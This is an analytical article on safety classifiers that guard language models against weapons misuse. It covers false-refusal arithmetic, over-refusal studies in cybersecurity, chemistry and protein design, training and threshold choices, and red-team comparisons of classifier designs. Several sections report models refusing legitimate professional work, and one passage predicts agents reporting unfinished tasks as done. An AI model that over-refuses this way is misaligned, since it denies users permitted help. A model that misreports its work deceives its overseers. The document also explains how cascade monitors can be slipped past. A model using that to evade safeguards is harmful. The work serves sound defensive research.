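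Whether a classifier keeps up therefore depends on the speed of the model it guards. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the time the classifier needs for a decision by the time the guarded model needs for a token. If the ratio is below 1, the classifier decides before the next token would reach the user. In the paper's tests, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took 9.8 ms per token and the 70-billion-parameter version took 99.2 ms. A classifier that needs 30 ms would finish before the larger model's next token, but the smaller model would generate about three tokens in that time. The system would then have to hold back those tokens or risk showing harmful text.

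Checking every token before its release removes that risk, but the total delay grows with the length of the reply. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured about 2.3 ms of added time per token for its own monitor on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and this figure barely changed with the length of the prompt or the reply. At that rate, the monitor would add about 1.4 seconds to a 607-token reply, the average length on Claude.ai.

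## Why harmless requests are refused

A safety classifier uses computing power on every request but wrongly refuses only a few. But requests for help with weapons are so rare that most of the requests even an accurate classifier blocks are probably harmless.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful and the classifier catches 95% of them, which is nine or ten. It would also produce about 3,800 false refusals if it blocked 0.38% of the harmless requests, or about 500 if it blocked 0.05%.

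If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then the share of its blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With the numbers above, about one block in 400 is correct at the higher false-positive rate and one in 54 at the lower. These results depend heavily on the assumption that 10 requests in a million are harmful, so the table varies that number and keeps the detection rate at 95%.

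| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests caught | Share of blocks that are correct, at 0.38% | Share of blocks that are correct, at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.25% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 20% | 66% |

Better detection would hardly change the first row, since a perfect detector would catch only 0.5 more harmful requests per million. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 harmless requests for half of the blocks to be correct. A false-positive rate of 2%, which looks good in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, would mean about 20,000 false refusals per million requests.

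The classifier may still be worth running. A refused user can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and a company might reasonably accept 400 false refusals to stop one person from getting help with a nerve agent. But developers work hard to lower false-positive rates that already look tiny, because even those rates can produce hundreds of false refusals for each dangerous request blocked.

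### Dual use

Some harmless requests are refused because they sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on over-refusal, gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). A better classifier can learn to allow this request because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

Dual-use requests are harder to classify because protection and attack depend on the same knowledge. A vaccine developer needs to know how a virus enters cells and which mutations help it escape antibodies. A toxicologist needs to know what dose of a poison kills, and a security tester may write working attack code to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker could ask for the same help in the same words. A classifier that sees only the text has to give identical requests identical scores, so a larger model or more training data can't fully solve the problem.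 *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, describes developers as either refusing broad areas of the subject or allowing more and risking misuse.

Broad rules can also cause false refusals when the classifier applies them correctly. Under its template, the input classifier in the 2025 system must flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, as well as any text too garbled to understand. The rule on ciphers and languages exists because attackers use codes to hide their requests, but it also applies to a hobbyist who teaches Claude an invented language and never mentions a chemical.

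Good evidence from computer security shows that protective work can look like an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of the prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing a computer's weak points before an attacker finds them. The models refused no requests for help with reading logs.

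These refusals came from the models themselves, not from separate classifiers, and the researchers also counted vague answers as refusals. The exact rates therefore don't apply to a system like Anthropic's, but the causes might, since developers also train classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless text.

Attack vocabulary explains only a small share of the refusals, despite the 30.5% rate. The published rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such vocabulary, and that fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals were for those prompts. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from different kinds of information, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together scored 0.57, while embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's overall meaning, scored 0.83. Refused prompts also tended to be similar in meaning.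 Of the prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for the other prompts. Someone working in one of these areas can therefore expect repeated refusals, even if they avoid the obvious words.

Users who explain who they are don't reliably avoid refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove those statements, that group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This may be because attackers make the same claims and a model can't check them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found a similar effect when users of small models invoked legal authority in criminal-law work.

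### Refusal rates in chemistry and biology

The 2025 system affected chemists much more than the average user. It blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions, about nine times the increase on Claude.ai. Claude already refused 3.6% without the classifiers, so they nearly doubled the refusals. Sharma and colleagues took the chemistry questions from WildChat conversations that a language model had identified as chemistry with at least 99% confidence. Half were single questions and half had several turns.

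The classifiers' false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's later biology classifiers had a similar problem with graduate-level questions.

Sharma and colleagues think the main cause is that the classifier doesn't understand difficult chemistry well enough, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve. They cite their comparison of classifier sizes, in which larger ones did better on chemistry. However, they fixed robustness at only 20% for that comparison, so it doesn't show how much a larger classifier would help a system meant to stop 95% of attacks. Graduate chemistry may also simply be closer to the restricted material, since both involve synthesis and purification. If so, a larger classifier would help less than they expect.

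Rates like these barely affect the average over all traffic. If advanced chemistry makes up 0.1% of conversations and the classifier blocks 26% of them, that adds only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five on advanced chemistry, of which the classifier would block one or two. Blocking all five would add only 0.1 points.

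Researchers have found even higher refusal rates in protein design. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same type of design task but target different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers ran every prompt five times on 19 models.

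The models refused between 0% and 91.5% of tasks on the human proteins, which carry no biosecurity warnings. Thirteen models refused 6% or less. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Both refused every task in the highest-risk group, so the newer model's extra refusals brought no improvement there. Refusals also varied by type of task. The four Claude models in the test together refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

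These rates combine the model's own refusals with those from any filter the provider runs, and an outsider can't separate the two. Almost all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues consider consistent with a filter that uses a few standard messages. The researchers also count refusals in the highest-risk group as correct detections, although the prompts describe legitimate research. Some of those refusals may also be false, since a protein that binds tightly to a toxin could be the start of an antidote.

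Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions from a medical exam set, but they couldn't confirm that a classifier was responsible.

### Errors over long conversations

A single flagged token ends a streamed reply, so the classifier has more chances to wrongly stop a longer reply. If errors at different tokens were independent, keeping false refusals to 0.05% of average-length Claude.ai replies (607 tokens) would require an error rate of about one in 1.2 million tokens. The actual requirement is less strict because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores.

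The same thing happens across a conversation. If the false-positive rate per exchange is $f$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal in $n$ exchanges is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

At 0.05% per exchange, this comes to about 9.5% over 200 exchanges. The table also includes 0.38% and 3.4%, but these are only illustrative as per-exchange rates because Anthropic measured them on whole conversations, some with several turns.

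| False-positive rate per exchange | 20 exchanges | 200 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.38% | 7.3% | 53% |
| 3.4% | 50% | 99.9% |

An AI agent that reads files, runs programs and checks the results can exchange 200 messages on a single task, more than most people exchange with a chatbot in one sitting. A short task can also fail if each step has a high refusal rate. On the human proteins in RefusalBench, the Claude models refused 10.1% of structure-prediction requests, 39.2% of requests to design a new protein and 48.3% of sequence-design requests. If refusals were independent, a project that needed one request of each type would finish only 28% of the time.

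Errors are probably not independent, however, because people ask about different things. Suppose that all the false refusals fall on 1% of users, who face a rate of 5% per exchange. The average across all users is still 0.05%. Over 200 exchanges, the affected users get ten false refusals on average, and nearly all of them get at least one. Only about 1% of sessions are interrupted, compared with 9.5% if errors were independent, but the product is close to useless for those users. The clusters that Campbell and colleagues found, and the high rates on advanced chemistry, suggest that real traffic is closer to this case than to the independent one.

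The input classifier also judges earlier turns again whenever the user adds a message, because the 2025 template has it check whether any turn in the dialogue is harmful. A harmless passage that has passed once will probably pass again, so 200 exchanges in one conversation are less likely to produce a false refusal than 200 separate conversations. But a harmless passage that triggers a block may keep triggering one until the user starts a new conversation. The risk per exchange may also rise as the conversation gets longer, because there is more text that could look suspicious. Flag rates broken down by conversation length would show which effect is larger.

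An agent may also handle a refusal worse than a person would. Campbell and colleagues argue that a person can rephrase a question, while an agent might leave a computer exposed and report that it has finished the job. They studied single prompts, so this is a prediction. Weidener and colleagues make a similar point about protein design, where each step needs the output of the one before, so a single refusal can end the whole process.

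### How researchers measure false refusals

The older benchmarks test whether a model overreacts to alarming language. XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts, found that models often refused because of particular words. OR-Bench uses the same idea with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. It tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

Researchers often score such a test by having a language model label each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because researchers use different parts of the benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest and reports the average of the two refusal rates.

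Recent models have made these tests less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran prompts from ten public collections on six models and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", meaning they had little left to measure. A good score on everyday prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles protein design, where several models refuse most harmless requests. It is even weaker evidence about a chemical-weapons classifier, which wouldn't be expected to flag a question about killing a computer process. The paper records blocks by a provider's classifier separately from the model's own refusals. Developers need that distinction because retraining the model won't stop the classifier from blocking harmless requests.

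Expert tests like RefusalBench use requests closer to the ones that cause trouble, but a refusal rate alone can still mislead. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 91.5% of the human-protein tasks and 95.3% of the highest-risk ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the human-protein tasks and 81.7% of the highest-risk ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtract the first rate from the second, which gives 0.04 for Kimi and 0.79 for Grok. This difference is more informative than the overall refusal rate, but it depends on their assumption that a model should refuse the highest-risk tasks. Expert tests also don't measure how many users send such requests.

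WildChat's real conversations represent ordinary use better than prompts written to provoke refusals. But researchers who use WildChat to set thresholds choose the refusal rate in advance, so that rate doesn't measure how often customers will be refused. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The two systems guarded different Claude models, so their traffic may have differed as well as their classifiers.

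Production traffic gives the most direct measure, but measuring low rates requires very large samples. The 2025 system's roughly 19 extra refusals were found in a sample of 5,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of that size would produce two or three flags on average, with an 8% chance of none. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would require around 100 flags, or 200,000 requests. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score live traffic without affecting what users see. The flag rate was 0.05% on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026.

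That figure includes correct blocks as well as false refusals, so false refusals can't exceed 0.05% of all requests. If the system catches 95% of harmful requests, the figure also means that at most about 530 requests per million were harmful, which rules out the bottom row of the first table. Within those limits, the flag rate could rise with no change to the classifier, because more attackers arrived or more biologists signed up. It could also fall because the classifier missed more attacks.

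To separate false refusals from correct blocks, someone has to review the flagged conversations and decide which were harmless. Dual-use questions may be as hard for the reviewer to judge as for the classifier, because the text often doesn't show why the person asked.

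## Lowering false refusals through rules, training data and thresholds

Developers can lower false refusals before deploying a classifier by changing its rules, training data or threshold. These changes take work during development but add no computation to a user's request. Sharma and colleagues cut refusals from 44% of traffic with their prototype to about 1.74%, but they made several such changes at once and also switched to a smaller model, so the overall drop doesn't show which change mattered most. They also ran experiments on individual steps.

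### Writing down what to allow

The first step is to write the constitution. The published one for chemical weapons lists a few harmful subjects and many more harmless ones, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Common medications and their uses; household chemicals; fireworks; fermentation; high-school lab procedures; very basic or vague information about chemical weapons |
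| Harmful, but not chemistry | Creating a bomb; creating a phishing scam; planning an assassination |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Gardening advice; game theory; making a sandwich; purification of natural gas; accessing a college laboratory |

Some entries in the last group reuse terms from the harmful list, which mentions purification, scaling up production, release systems and access to laboratories. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and release systems for a computer program. These entries presumably keep the classifier from treating the words themselves as evidence of a weapon.

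The chemistry entries mostly cover school-level topics and household products. That may be one reason the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions, although Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of the subject.

To test the value of the harmless list, the researchers trained classifiers without the examples generated from it. They kept a fixed pool of ordinary prompts and replies, so these classifiers still saw plenty of harmless text. Including the list improved robustness by over 40%. (The paper's text doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain.)

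Including harmless examples in the training data helps a classifier stop attacks. Without them, the classifier gives higher scores to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false refusals within the limit, and more attacks get through. A developer who adds harmless examples could instead keep the same level of protection and refuse fewer harmless requests.

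In a second experiment, the researchers removed one group of harmless categories at a time. Every removal clearly reduced performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Even the sandwich-and-gardening group helped, although the classifiers were also trained on the fixed pool of ordinary text. The researchers show the effect sizes only in a chart.

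Developers can also add harmless subjects to the list when they find that a classifier refuses them too often. Sharma and colleagues did this in preliminary experiments, and retraining the classifier with the new categories reduced false positives. This only works for mistakes that someone notices, so specialists whose requests rarely appear in the test traffic benefit least.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found a similar effect when the answering model itself was trained to refuse. Models trained on harmful requests alongside Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions, refused many harmless requests. They refused far fewer when the harmless examples contained the same trigger phrases as the harmful requests. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can appear in harmful requests but are also routine in database work.

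### Generating the examples

Next, a language model with no refusal training writes prompts for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to each prompt. This model still sometimes refuses, so another language model filters out the refusals. A refusal left among the harmful replies would train the output classifier to flag replies like "I can't help with that" as harmful.

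The developers then vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The classifier needs this variety to recognise disguised attacks, but it can also learn to flag the disguise itself, even when the request is harmless.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes how translated training data caused false positives in an openly available prompt classifier modelled on Anthropic's method. For an early version, the company translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned that text in a non-Latin script was probably unsafe. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The company then translated both harmful and harmless examples.

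That only partly solved the problem. On a multilingual test, the smaller of the two released models wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in the "Indic" group and 62.7% in the "Southeast Asian" group, compared with 22.1% in English. The published averages match a test called PolyGuardPrompts, which includes only Hindi from the first group and only Thai from the second.

The cause of the high rates remains unclear. Astroware attributes them partly to a shortage of harmful examples in these languages, but by its own figures, such examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and only 26.7% of the data for its European and Semitic group, where the false-positive rate was 16.2%.

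Training classifiers on automatically generated attacks can cause a different kind of over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues had one language model invent long, multi-turn attacks and other models judge whether the attacks produced harmful replies. Classifiers trained on every attack judged successful refused too much. Many of the replies didn't answer the original question, so the researchers kept only attacks whose replies overlapped with those of an unguarded model.

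They also balanced the attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is and whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and questions generally made up less than 2% of the training data. Evidently, a small amount of badly chosen data can noticeably change how often a classifier refuses.

### Ordinary requests and near misses

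The training data also includes pools of harmless requests that don't come from the constitution. Anthropic collected its pool from outside contractors instead of using customers' conversations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

Adding harmless data can also weaken a classifier. When Astroware first merged its translations without controlling the proportions, harmless translations made up 65.6% of the data, and the classifier caught fewer harmful prompts in English.

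*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive that need different training data. A baseline false positive is an everyday request that the classifier flags because of an aggressive tone, unusual formatting or a stray word. Adding more everyday examples to the training data helps with this kind. A boundary false positive is a request close to a prohibited subject, such as a fire investigator's question about accelerants.

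For boundary cases, Astroware paired every harmful subcategory with a harmless twin that has the same subject and, where possible, the same vocabulary, but a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or clinical work. A request for help with arson and its twin about forensic analysis might both use the words "accelerant" and "pour pattern", so the classifier can't separate them by vocabulary. The full data set has 1.26 million examples, including a small share held back for testing. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a prohibited subject, and 17% are ordinary requests.

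The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven English benchmarks and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 90.9. The best other open classifier in the comparison, which was about nine times larger, scored 87.0.

The main results don't include a version trained without the twins, so it is hard to know how much they contributed. The training material also drew on the training portions of several of the benchmarks, including ToxicChat and WildGuard, where HaloGuard had its largest leads. Familiarity with their style may explain some of the advantage.

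The company also reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that 97% of the false positives were real mistakes, but that 77% of the apparently missed attacks were mislabeled in the benchmarks. The first finding is more convincing than the second because the reviewers applied the company's own rules.

HaloGuard's use of near misses seems to conflict with advice from Sharma and colleagues, who warn against "harmless" examples that are too close to the classification boundary and left automatically generated attacks out of their chemical-weapons system for that reason. Labelling may explain the difference. Astroware generates its near misses from written rules about what makes each one acceptable, and software rejects or rewrites any that contain usable instructions. Examples from an automated attack generator lack these safeguards, so some labelled "harmless" may be harmful. Cunningham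 and colleagues also list targeted data about the intended boundary as future work on false positives.

### Tests with trigger words

Some classifiers look for prompt injection, instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that these classifiers often react to single words like "ignore", and introduced NotInject, a test made up of harmless prompts that contain words common in real attacks.

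*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used this test on LLaDA-Guard, a new classifier, and several others.

| Classifier | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Granite | 1.77% | not listed here | 10.62% |

The samples are small. Qwen3Guard's 3.54% comes from four prompts out of about 113. Good results on this test don't rule out false refusals elsewhere. Google's ShieldGemma had no false positives on NotInject either, but *TRACE* (2026) found that the ShieldGemma models flagged safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. *TRACE* tested 18 classifiers on prompts, answers and the reasoning that some models write before answering.

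### Training and scale

Developers create the classifier by further training an existing language model on the examples. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. A model already trained to be helpful and harmless and one with additional training to be helpful at any cost both did worse. The researchers think assistant training creates biases that conflict with the constitution. For example, a model that has learned to treat all discussion of explosives as harmful would have to unlearn this to become a classifier that flags only chemical weapons.

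The researchers also varied three aspects of training and measured how many attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They give the amounts only in charts, but the trends are clear enough.

- Size: detection rose with the size of the classifier, and the larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques.
- Training data: classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially as the researchers trained them on larger portions of the data.
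- Text variations: more kinds of translation, rewording and disguise generally improved detection. The researchers used a quarter of the training data for this experiment, so the effect might differ at full scale.

The output classifiers did better on the "unfamiliar" attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The attack techniques were new to the input classifier, but the replies they produced weren't necessarily new to the output classifier. Many of these attacks also made the guarded model answer less sensibly, which may have made its replies look more suspicious.

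A larger classifier makes every request more expensive. More data and more variations cost money only during training, so they are the better option for a developer who also wants to reduce computing costs. For example, the 2025 system used a smaller model than the prototype, with more training data and more variations.

### Choosing the thresholds

The last step is to decide what score leads to a block. The 2025 system had one threshold for the input classifier, $\tau_{\text{in}}$, and one for the output classifier, $\tau_{\text{out}}$. Written as a formula, the researchers' search for the best pair was

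$$\max_{\tau_{\text{in}},\,\tau_{\text{out}}} \text{TPR}(\tau_{\text{in}}, \tau_{\text{out}})$$

subject to

$$\Delta F_{\text{multi}} \le 0.5, \qquad F_{\text{single}} \le 5, \qquad \Delta F_{\text{OR}} \le 5.$$

TPR is the share of attacks the system catches. $F$ is its false-positive rate in percent, and $\Delta F$ is the increase over the unguarded model in percentage points. The first limit applies to WildChat conversations with several turns, the second to WildChat conversations with a single question, and the last to OR-Bench.

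The two thresholds have to be set together because either classifier can block a conversation. If each blocks 0.3% of harmless conversations, the total could be from 0.3%, if they block the same conversations, to 0.6%, if they block entirely different ones. Searching for a good pair of thresholds takes little computing, because once the researchers have each conversation's input score and highest output score, they can work out the effect of any pair without running the classifiers again.

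With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| $\tau_{\text{in}}$ | $\tau_{\text{out}}$ | $\Delta F_{\text{multi}}$ | $F_{\text{single}}$ | $\Delta F_{\text{OR}}$ | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 96% |

The best pair is 0.7 and 0.8. The pairs in the last two rows catch more attacks, but one exceeds the limit for multi-turn conversations and the other exceeds the limit for OR-Bench.

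The limits allow an increase ten times as large on OR-Bench as on ordinary multi-turn conversations. This makes sense if the aim is to protect most users, since few send prompts like those in OR-Bench. No limit applied specifically to chemistry, so the search could still result in frequent false refusals for chemists as long as the averages stayed low.

The researchers also appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same collection of attacks that they drew their held-out test from. That would inflate the reported detection rate, though probably only slightly, because the search adjusted only two numbers.

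HaloGuard sets a separate threshold for each of its labels, which combine a verdict with a policy category. A developer can then block suspected weapons requests more readily than questions about medicines or the law.

### Comparing classifiers fairly

Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate, because lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. The 18 classifiers in *TRACE* have such different false-positive rates that ranking them by attacks caught would partly measure how readily each one refuses requests.

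If researchers set every classifier to flag at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did with 0.1% of WildChat, any remaining difference in detection comes from the classifiers themselves. The best design at 0.1% may not be the best at 1%, so researchers should compare classifiers at a rate close to the one the developer plans to use.

### Requests that depend on intent

Better rules can't resolve dual-use requests, which a researcher and an attacker might word the same way. The chemical-weapons constitution, for instance, covers the production and purification of any Schedule 1 chemical. One of these chemicals, a nitrogen mustard, is also a cancer drug. A pharmaceutical chemist who asks how to purify it has a lawful purpose, but a classifier that follows the rule will block the question. If the developer added an exception for drug manufacturing, an attacker could claim to manufacture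 drugs.

HaloGuard's twins have the same limitation. Astroware describes each pair as keeping the subject fixed and changing only the intent, but a classifier can learn only from how intent appears in the text. The harmless twins are written from a scholar's or defender's point of view and contain no operational instructions. An attacker can imitate that point of view to get past a classifier that relies on it, while a classifier that relies on the absence of instructions will refuse professionals who need them.

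*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that safety systems face this problem because they lack trustworthy information about who is asking and why. It proposes refusing sensitive requests by default and giving users access to particular categories once they verify their credentials. The classifier then only has to identify which category an answer belongs to, which it can do from the text.

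## Checking whole exchanges in two stages

In Anthropic's 2025 system, the output classifier received the reply without the prompt, and better training data or thresholds would not change that. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output checks with a single classifier that processes the prompt and the reply together. This seems to have made the system harder to break, but it also took more computing power, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier to screen the traffic first.

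### Judging the reply beside its prompt

A reply such as "yes, but use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or something dangerous, depending on the question. The older design was weak at catching replies that were harmful only in light of their prompts, because neither classifier compared the reply with the prompt.

An exchange classifier compares the prompt with the reply. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. While the guarded model writes its reply, the exchange classifier receives the new tokens in small batches and scores each batch in the context of the whole conversation. The system caches the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process it again for every batch.

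Cunningham and colleagues used an input classifier based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, unchanged, as the exchange classifier, so they didn't need a new training method. It may have worked well because an input classifier already processes the model's earlier replies in long conversations. They could have kept the output classifier as an extra check, but they chose the simpler design.

The added context could also prevent some false refusals. A sentence about ricin in leftover bean mash looks less suspicious when it follows a question about how factories press castor oil. This may partly explain why the exchange classifier refused about half as much production traffic as the older design.

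### The red-team comparison

To compare the two designs, Cunningham and colleagues set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and Anthropic paid outside attackers to look for universal jailbreaks. The attackers had eight CBRN questions, and Anthropic graded the answers by the same method and pass mark as in the 2024 bug bounty. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five questions.

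| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| Attacks with passing answers to all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find those attacks | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
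| Classifier cost | 1 | about 1.5 |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell by a factor of 2.1, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of two. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about 25% of the time. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the vulnerabilities as independent when one skilled attacker can find several. The longer search time also favours the exchange classifier, but it comes from a single attack, and the attacker estimated the hours.

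The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because Anthropic had earlier found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That seems reasonable, though a test with the same guarded model would have settled the question.

Evading classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two methods that could get past the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers still considered the weakness worth fixing, because the difference between the two results suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less. Neither method produced replies that depended on the prompt for their meaning, so these figures don't show how much accuracy attackers would lose by using such replies.

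The exchange classifier uses one and a half times as much compute as the older design. If the older design added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the exchange classifier would add about 36%.

### Escalating instead of refusing

In a cascade, a first-stage classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange. The system passes flagged exchanges to a more accurate second-stage classifier, which decides whether to refuse. This reduces total compute because most exchanges go through only the first stage. A user whose harmless question triggers the first stage should notice a short delay at most.

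The first stage can therefore have a false-positive rate that would be too high for a classifier working alone. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage flagged about 10% of traffic, presumably nearly all of it harmless. At that rate, it would send about 100,000 of every million requests to the second stage. The whole system refused 0.036% of production traffic in its first week, or 360 requests per million, so the second stage would clear more than 99% of what it received.

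Both stages were exchange classifiers. The researchers trained the second from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first from an internal model about a third of its size and cost. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. They set the second stage's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it ran alone. Because only the second stage can refuse a request, adding the first can't increase the number of false refusals.

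### The cost of two stages

Let $r$ be the first stage's cost per exchange as a fraction of the second's, and $e$ the share of traffic that the first stage escalates. If escalated exchanges are about as long as the others, the cost of the cascade, compared with running the second stage on everything, is

$$r + e = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.$$

Together, the two stages use 0.43 in relative compute, a 2.3-fold reduction. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

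The paper reports a larger saving, 5.4-fold, because it compares the cascade with the original exchange classifier, which used an older model and a less efficient pipeline. Even if the new second stage had processed all the traffic, it would have used a third of the compute that the original classifier did. The newer model and pipeline therefore contributed more to the saving than the cascade did.

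The reported figures are not quite consistent. A threefold reduction in computation followed by a 2.3-fold reduction would give almost a sevenfold reduction, but the reported total is 5.4-fold, which leaves only a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. Rounding may explain part of the gap. The second stage may also need more computation per exchange when it runs only occasionally, because it has to process a long conversation from the beginning instead of using cached results from earlier turns. The first stage's share of the computation would then be less than 77%, unless the researchers calculated that share from the same approximate figures.

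The formula also shows where further savings could come from. Apart from the first row, these combinations are hypothetical.

| First stage's cost (second stage = 1) | Traffic escalated | Cost of the cascade | First stage's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 0.38 | 87% |
| 0.33 | 1% | 0.34 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 30% | 0.40 | 25% |
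| 0.01 | 10% | 0.11 | 9% |

Escalating less traffic saves little when the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, because the total can't fall below that third. A first stage that used a tenth as much compute as the second could escalate three times as much traffic and still use slightly less compute overall. Cunningham and colleagues therefore later replaced the first-stage model with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run.

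### Attacks that the first stage misses

The main weakness of a cascade is that the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage fails to flag. An attacker therefore only has to get past the first classifier, which uses less computing power and is less accurate.

Suppose the first stage flags 97% of attacks and the second would catch 95% if it checked every exchange. The cascade then catches between 92% and 95% of attacks. It catches 95% if the second stage would also have missed every attack that the first stage misses, and 92% if the second stage would have caught all of those. At the same thresholds, the cascade can't catch more attacks than the second stage would alone.

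Anthropic trained both stages with the same standard pipeline, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. If so, adding the first stage loses little protection compared with running the second stage on everything. But the first stage's threshold depends on attacks Anthropic already knew about, and the small model might give a new kind of attack a low score even if the larger one would detect it. Lowering the threshold is a precaution that takes fairly little extra computing, since escalating 15% of traffic instead of 10% would raise the cascade's compute use only from 0.43 to 0.48.

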